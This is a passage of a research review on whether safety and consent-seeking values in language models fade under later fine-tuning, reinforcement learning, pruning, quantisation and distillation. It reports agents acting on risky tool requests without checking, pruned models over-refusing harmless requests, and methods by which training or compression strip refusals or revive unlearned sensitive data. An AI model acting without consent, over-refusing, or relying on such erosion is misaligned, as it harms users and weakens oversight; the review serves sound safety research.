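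These results are only weak evidence about whether values fade when training stops rewarding them, because the later examples taught the opposite of the earlier ones. If scarce capacity explained the loss, we would expect larger models to retain their alignment training better, but they lost it sooner, perhaps because they learn faster from any new data.

The size of a dataset can't be the whole explanation either. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 harmless examples at a time and varied only which examples they used. They measured safety by how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded:

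| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to be short-answer tasks, whose format differed from the models' usual wordy style. A format mismatch unrelated to safety was therefore associated with about three times as many successful attempts. After training on these examples, the models' outputs were also somewhat closer to those of the pretrained models, as Ji and colleagues' account predicts. But when Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction back to the pretrained weights, they found only modest correlations, and only in the final layer.

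Reinforcement learning can also weaken alignment. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models to answer ordinary questions with a search tool gradually eroded the safe behavior they had learned from instruction tuning. It also reports that further training restored this behavior within 200 steps.

### Safety training that lasted

The experiment closest to the office agent's situation found much less erosion. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much, or wants files deleted to free up disk space. A safe agent finds out what it needs to know, or asks, before it acts.

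Plaut trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse attempts at half the tasks, and tested them on the other half. Some models trained only for safety, some only for helpfulness, and some for one and then the other. He measured how much of the safety training survived by

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

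where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is 1 if the later training does no harm to safety, and 0 if the agent ends up no safer than one that trained only for helpfulness. With invented scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, in that order, it is 0.84.

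The actual average was also 0.84 at both penalty strengths Plaut tried, so 84% of the safety gains survived. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. Helpfulness gains hardly survived safety training, with average persistence of 11% and 4%.

Plaut had removed every reference to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, and the safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in his training data ($R^2 = 0.01$). The later training therefore barely rewarded or penalised safety, which makes this a better test of whether an unrewarded value fades than experiments that train the opposite behaviour.

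To explain this, he hypothesizes that safety and helpfulness overlap when an agent uses tools. For example, an agent that checks the right dose avoids harm and also does more of what the user wanted. Safety training may therefore leave the agent at a point where small changes would hardly make it more helpful, so helpfulness training would change it little. However, safer models were consistently less helpful across all his training runs ($R^2 = 0.77$), which suggests that the overlap is limited.

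A penalty for departing from the earlier model doesn't explain the persistence, because the same penalty applied during safety training, which changed behaviour much more. Plaut tested only one benchmark and one training method, and he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Before his own training, all the open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety, although developers had already given the four main models safety training. An agent may therefore ignore consent because its earlier training never extended to tool use, and an observer could mistake this for a value that had faded.

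In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that opinions can also survive later training that doesn't depend on them. At many points during training, they asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration. For each answer, they estimated the probability that it supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. They defined drift as the change in these probabilities over a stage of training.

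Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, set most of these stances early on. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning on a different dataset left neutrality almost unchanged and increased support for immigration instead.

Further training on people's preferences between answers usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so they provide little signal to change the stances. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could change the models' stances. We would expect this if a value mostly stays the same until the reward depends on it.

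Some stances shifted anyway. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with one training method, 0.01 with another, and 0.27 with a third, SimPO. SimPO is the only one of the three that doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy of itself, and it also produced the largest shifts towards support on abortion and immigration. The methods differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that keeping a model near its earlier behaviour preserves values that don't affect the reward.

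### How far behaviour moves

Forgetting may depend more on how much the new training changes behaviour than on which old abilities the reward ignores. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability, even without a penalty for change.

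To find out why, they trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so the network could answer perfectly in many different ways. The KL divergence between the original and the retrained network, measured on the digits alone, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. In language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. In the small network, the size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in internal activity predicted it about as poorly.

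Models forget less under reinforcement learning because it reweights answers they already give. Suppose a network shown a 4 answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time, and an odd digit otherwise, and a new task accepts any even digit. Rewarding every even answer equally and discarding the rest leads to 75% "4" and 25% "2". Of all the distributions that give only even answers, this is the closest to the original, with a divergence of 0.32 bits. A network that imitates a teacher who always answers "2" is just as correct on the new task, but its divergence is 2.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent.

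They also worked out which perfect answers were closest to the small network's original behaviour. Supervised training on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so how far behaviour moves seems to matter more than the training method.

This suggests that the office agent is more likely to lose its regard for consent when training overhauls how it handles ordinary requests than when training slightly improves its existing habits, even if neither kind of training rewards consent. But the tests mostly covered knowledge and skills. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities, though they suggest interference and limited capacity as possible causes.

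### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can stop reinforcing a behaviour even when the reward hasn't changed. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied a common method in which the model gives several answers to each prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for those answers and less likely if it is below. When all the answers are correct, they earn the same reward, so the prompt has no effect on the model.

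Suppose the reward does count asking for consent, the agent asks 99% of the time, and training uses groups of eight answers. All eight answers will ask in 92% of groups, and those groups will teach the agent nothing about consent. If the rate drops to 80%, all eight will ask in only 17% of groups, so the training signal returns. But if other training pushes the rate down to 1%, none of the eight will ask in 92% of groups, and the agent will rarely produce the behaviour that the reward would reinforce.

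Even when the prompts and rewards stay the same, a model can alter what it effectively trains on as it changes. Shen and colleagues call forgetting that arises this way endogenous. To isolate this effect, they used the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured the unrecovered loss, the average gap between the model's best earlier success rate on a prompt and its current rate.

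The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. On programming problems, for example, a Llama model lost 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. Both orders used the same network size and training examples, so a theory based only on the best use of capacity would predict no difference. Similar forgetting occurred in another test even when the data still included prompts that the model always answered correctly, so the missing training signal is not the only cause.

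Repeating old successes during reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. In the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, forgetting on mathematics fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points. A penalty for departing from the original model was less reliable. The original model could already solve nearly all of the programming problems, and the penalty preserved most of that ability, but on mathematics it allowed more forgetting than repetition did. Such a penalty can't protect an ability that the model gained only during the later training.

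In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents lose over a single training run. They saved 100 checkpoints of an agent that was learning to answer questions by searching. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the test questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Some of the difference probably reflects questions that the agent could answer only erratically, since three successes out of 100 were enough to count. Still, using the old checkpoints to teach the best one raised average accuracy on search tasks by 2.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the model.

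These experiments all used tasks with checkable answers, and none tested whether a value fades. They do make it plausible that reinforcement learning could weaken a rarely used habit, such as asking for consent.

### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that goes unused

An agent that stops asking for consent may no longer represent whether a colleague has agreed, or it may still represent this and act regardless. The rate of asking drops in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities for factual knowledge. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new ones.

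Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model, briefly trained them on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. The copies got nearly all of these right, and even those taken at the end of training on the new people scored 96%. The invented facts are unrelated to one another, so training on one half could not have taught the other, and the model must have kept them. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

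They also restored a chat model's lost safety behaviour almost completely with only ten examples. This is weaker evidence that the original representation had survived, because values are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model might rebuild a rule about safety or consent from a few examples and its general knowledge of people.

Palit and colleagues found that new training can hide old facts and then bring them back. Their transformer learned facts about two groups of people, and each group's answers came from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, then partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and finally declined slowly.

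The collapse happened because the new training shifted the model's activity in the same way for every fact, which favoured answers from the second group's half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's outputs, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. The recovery depended on layers that rescale activity to a fixed size. In such a layer, a large shared shift shrinks the differences in activity between facts. The model needs those differences to learn the new facts, so further training eventually reduces the shift. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting damage.

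They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a released language model. Old facts came back during training when the new facts were arbitrary details of invented people, but not when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, where the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company. The shared shift kept helping the model with these new facts, so training never reversed it. Even in the product case, removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

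Office tasks may be more like the products than the invented people, because they share a pattern in which the agent does well by acting promptly. Training could therefore give the agent a general tendency to act at once, which would hide its knowledge of consent as long as the tendency kept earning reward. The knowledge itself would fade much more slowly.

Measurements of a model's internal features also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most information in place. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same features through 13 checkpoints. They changed gradually, and only about ten changed substantially. The largest change was nearly five times as big in layer 27 as in layer 6, so training mostly adjusted activity close to the output. But stable average activity doesn't guarantee that a feature still responds to the right situations.

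No study seems to have varied how often a value affects reward and probed the value's representation throughout training. *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex* (2021) comes closest to testing the effect on representations. It trained a small simulated cortex to sort coloured shapes, and varied how much reward, as opposed to unsupervised learning, shaped the network's representations. The more reward shaped them, the less information the network kept about the images (reward's influence had a correlation of 0.68 with reconstruction error). When the task was to sort by colour, images reconstructed from the network's activity showed coloured blobs without shapes.

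That network dropped what did not affect its reward, but the reward was shaping its representations while they formed. A language model starts reinforcement learning with representations already built in pretraining, and evidence from larger models suggests that these change slowly. Plaut's agents are the best match for a value that training stops rewarding, but he measured only their behaviour. Nobody knows whether the 16% of safety gains that disappeared was erased or only hidden.

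## What is lost when a finished model is pruned or quantised

Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers can use this to test directly whether scarce capacity erodes rarely used values. They measure what the model does, cut its capacity by a known amount, and see what it loses first. Many of these cuts take only minutes and involve no further training, so they avoid some complications of studying compression during pretraining or forgetting during fine-tuning.

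### Three ways to shrink a model

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. A popular method called Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is when the model reads a small sample of text, known as calibration data. It gives the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $j$ to unit $i$ the score

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared activity over the sample. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one input is active at every token, and another is equally active but only at the one token in ten thousand where consent is at issue. The second input's total is a hundred times smaller, so its weights have to be a hundred times larger to get the same score. The harm from a mistake about consent doesn't affect the score at all.

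Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Using four bits instead of the usual 16 takes a quarter of the memory but allows only 16 values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to give the same output probabilities as a larger one, the teacher. The student often starts as a pruned copy of the teacher. Distillation takes far more computation than pruning or quantisation, but it lets the student reorganise what it keeps.

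### Rare and atypical images

In an early study of image recognition, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But performance on 637 categories changed significantly more or less than average, and the networks' most common answer changed for about 10% of the images.

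Eighty-five people examined a sample of images and found that the affected ones more often showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. The affected images were also about twice as likely to have a wrong or inadequate label, so some of what the networks lost was not worth keeping. Quantising to 8 bits did much less damage than heavy pruning.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. Removing 95% of the weights raised the rate at which the networks wrongly called men blond by half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while the rate for women rose by 6% in relative terms. The researchers concluded that pruning preserves overall performance by doing worse on rare groups. However, the effect on the rare group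 depends on which error one counts. The networks already missed 63% of blond men before pruning, and that rate rose by 8% in relative terms, compared with 40% for blond women.

*Prune Responsibly* (2020) found more generally that performance deteriorated most on underrepresented and complex classes, after accounting for differences in network type, dataset and pruning technique. In both of Hooker's studies, pruning took place during training, so the networks could adapt to having fewer weights. Developers usually prune language models after training, so those models cannot adapt in this way.

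### Which facts a damaged model loses first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing whole layers. The other three were standard compression methods: Wanda, another pruning method called SparseGPT, and a quantisation method called GPTQ. They described the share of ability left on task $m$ after an amount of damage $d$ as

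$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}$$

where $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage and $n_m$ is the task's fragility. If one task is four times as fragile as another, it keeps only 41% of its ability when the sturdier task keeps 80%.

Tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the median correlation between failure orders was 0.90 for different kinds of random damage, and 0.875 for random damage and compression. Tasks failed earlier if the intact model had given the right answer a smaller lead over the alternatives. Rare facts were also lost earlier. For questions about capital cities, how well the answer survived had a correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appeared together in a large text collection. When the answer was a code supplied in the prompt, which the model did not need to have stored, the correlation was only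 0.08.

Random damage doesn't depend on how useful information is, so this order probably reflects how firmly training had established each ability. Training may establish common facts more firmly because they affect the loss more often, or just because the network gets more practice with them. The shared order did not hold for long answers such as computer code, and under GPTQ the order differed between models.

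Heavy quantisation has a similar effect on vocabulary. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of the definitions they had got right, but most could still put the words in a sentence. After quantisation, one model that had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The small models lost more rare words than common ones, while most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions.

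Singh and colleagues cite an apparently contrary result from Wu and colleagues, who found that compressed models lost more accuracy on questions about popular entities than about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to measuring the popularity of the subject instead of the answer. In their own data, the frequency of the capital (the answer) predicted which facts survived compression, but the frequency of the country (the subject) did not.

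### Safety, fairness and ethics after compression

Several studies have measured behaviour closer to human values. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, applied seven compression methods to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which gave 17 pairs of method and model. They measured how much of the original model's performance each compressed model retained on knowledge, reasoning, multilingual tasks and following instructions. They also calculated six reliability scores, each relative to the original model:

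| Score | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Getting facts right, correcting false claims and not flattering the user |
| Robustness | Coping with noisy or unfamiliar inputs |
| Ethics | Judging moral scenarios, choosing acceptable actions, and understanding the model's own role and social situations |
| Safety | Resisting tricks that elicit harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, and answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous |
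| Fairness | Avoiding stereotypes, unequal treatment of groups and preferences between them |
| Privacy | Handling sensitive information carefully and not revealing personal details |

Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with retained performance (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). Safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) did not correlate significantly with it. But with only 17 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant, so the test could have missed moderate relationships with fairness or privacy.

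The safety result comes from averaging three very different tests. The original Llama model refused 87% of harmful requests, and its two distilled versions refused only 36%. Their safety scores were still 84 and 86 out of 100, because they did about as well as the original at resisting tricks and better at answering harmless requests. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind will tend to improve on that last test. In the published scores, refusal of harmful requests alone has a rank correlation of about 0.83 with retained performance, so this part of safety did deteriorate along with general ability.

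The test of resistance to tricks is also the least reliable. The automatic judge agreed with a human only 61.5% of the time in a small sample, and three of the four pruned Llama models have the same score, 90.97.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues found that pruning usually lowered a model's overall trustworthiness, while 4-bit quantisation changed it little (*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, 2026). Using Wanda to remove two of every four weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its ethics score from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%, but doubled its fairness score from 36% to 72%. A damaged model can therefore look fairer, perhaps because it no longer responds consistently to the details that the fairness tests vary.

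They also compared ways to use a fixed amount of memory. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model quantised to 4 bits scored 64% overall, compared with 51% for an unquantised model a third of its size that uses roughly as much memory. This suggests that many imprecise weights can be a better use of memory than fewer precise ones. However, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored only 55%, mostly because of a very low fairness score, so the overall score doesn't rise steadily with capacity.

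Distilling a 7-billion-parameter model into a 3-billion-parameter one raised the smaller model's score from 54.9% to 56.5%, above the larger model's score. Lin and colleagues did not report results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without a teacher, so the extra training could explain the gain.

Languages provide another test of whether compression first damages what was rare in the training data. Von Rad and colleagues found that compression often harmed multilingual performance more than knowledge tested in English. But languages with little training data did not consistently lose more than others.

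### Stereotypes in pruned models

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested whether pruned models still withhold judgement when they lack evidence. They pruned three models randomly, by weight size and with Wanda, and asked each version 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. Each question gave too little information, so the right answer was always "unknown". One of the other two answers matched a stereotype.

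Pruning half the weights of Mistral-7B with Wanda raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 3.5%. But the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%, well above the third expected from guessing. The researchers argue that Wanda optimises for the wrong objective because it keeps the weights that are most active in ordinary text and may discard those that help a model recognise ambiguity.

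The other two models fit this explanation less well. At the same level of pruning, Wanda left their rates of stereotyped answers almost unchanged, although their perplexity rose by 28% and 47%. When Phi-3.5, one of the two, was pruned by removing its smallest weights instead of with Wanda, the rate rose from 15% to about a third. Wanda is therefore not generally worse for fairness than a cruder method.

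After pruning removed 70% of their weights, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on 48% to 59% of the questions where they had never given one before. This need not mean that pruning created new prejudice, because a model guessing at random would do the same on 87% of questions. One of the three models, Gemma, chose the stereotype a third of the time and "unknown" a third of the time, so it may have been guessing.

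### Shorter reasoning

Developers can also make a model reason more briefly before it answers, which saves computation on each answer without reducing the number of weights. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had shortened reasoning with the originals on safety, performance in 29 languages, and whether they state that a question can't be answered from the text provided.

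The clearest loss of safety came from L1, which uses reinforcement learning to shorten reasoning. One version of Qwen3-8B trained with L1 refused 59% of harmful requests, down from 69%, and completed more of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents. But it became slightly better at the multilingual test and at recognising unanswerable questions.

L1 also changes the model's weights, so the loss of safety could come from the further training instead of the shorter reasoning. Telling the original model to be concise leaves its weights unchanged. With this instruction, its refusal rate fell to 63%, but it completed slightly fewer harmful agent tasks, and the refusal rates of two other models hardly changed. These results are only weak evidence that safe behaviour depends on enough time to reason.

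Zeng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers chosen to both shorten reasoning and preserve alignment. This cut the length of reasoning by 19.3%. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by less than 4 points, and the refusal rate rose in two other models. The training objective can therefore matter as much as the amount of computation saved.

### The rule for choosing what to cut

Pruning can even make a model safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe answers from a model and calculated a version of the Wanda score for each weight on each set, counting only activity during the answers. They then divided each weight's unsafe score by its safe score and, over several rounds, removed weights with high ratios.

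Removing about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in this way cut its rate of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. The model also refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 23%, and its general usefulness fell from 8.1 to 7.1 on a 10-point scale. Removing 3% evenly across the model in one pass instead reduced usefulness to 2.7 and left 11.2% of answers unsafe. The amount removed was about the same, so capacity alone can't explain the difference.

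Other methods protect safe behaviour directly. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that a Llama model pruned by 30% had a refusal accuracy of 74% when the parts that matter most for alignment were protected, compared with 58% without protection. *Q-realign* (2026) tunes quantisation to restore safe behaviour that a model lost in fine-tuning.

Even the choice of calibration data can determine what survives. When von Rad and colleagues pruned the Llama model using reasoning problems, it solved 55% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 37% when they used ordinary web text. With targeted methods like these, developers can change the usual order of loss, which Wang and Bagci found even under random damage.

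Compression provides limited evidence about resource rationality. A resource-rational method would remove whatever contributes least to expected reward for the space it takes up. Most methods instead judge weights by their size, by their activity on a small sample of text, or by how well the compressed layers reproduce the original ones. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this last measure, reconstruction error, gives quantisation no signal to preserve behaviour. If a pruned office agent stops asking for consent, that doesn't show that asking was a poor use of its capacity, because the pruning may not have used any data in which consent mattered.

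Distillation comes closer to a resource-rational choice because the student is trained within its smaller budget. But it is trained to match the teacher's outputs on the training text, so a rare refusal has little effect on the training objective here too, however much harm it prevents.

### Knowing what is ethical and acting on it

Compression may weaken a model's tendency to act ethically more than its ability to judge what is ethical. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, one of the distilled Llama models scored 60% on judging moral scenarios, against the original's 63%, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87% to 36%. The gap was smaller in the Llama model pruned with Wanda, which removed two of every four weights. Its moral judgement score fell from 63% to 59% and its refusal rate from 87% to 60%.

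The two tests also differ in format. Judging a scenario mostly means picking from a few answers, while refusing a request means writing a suitable reply. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models lose the ability to produce an answer before they lose the ability to choose it, even when both require the same knowledge. The gap between judgement and refusal could therefore partly reflect a general weakness in producing answers, rather than the loss of a disposition specific to ethics.

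Si and colleagues provide better evidence that pruning can change a model's disposition without removing the knowledge behind it. Their pruned model recognised unsafe requests as well as before but was more likely to refuse them. Pruning that makes a model less safe might also leave this recognition intact and only make refusal less likely.

Quantisation can also bring back knowledge that a model had stopped using. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. A likely reason is that the training changed many weights only slightly, and rounding cancelled the changes, as when 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Safety training could be fragile for the same reason. If small weight changes late in training taught an agent to ask for consent, quantisation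 could undo that habit but leave most of what the agent had learned about consent in pretraining.
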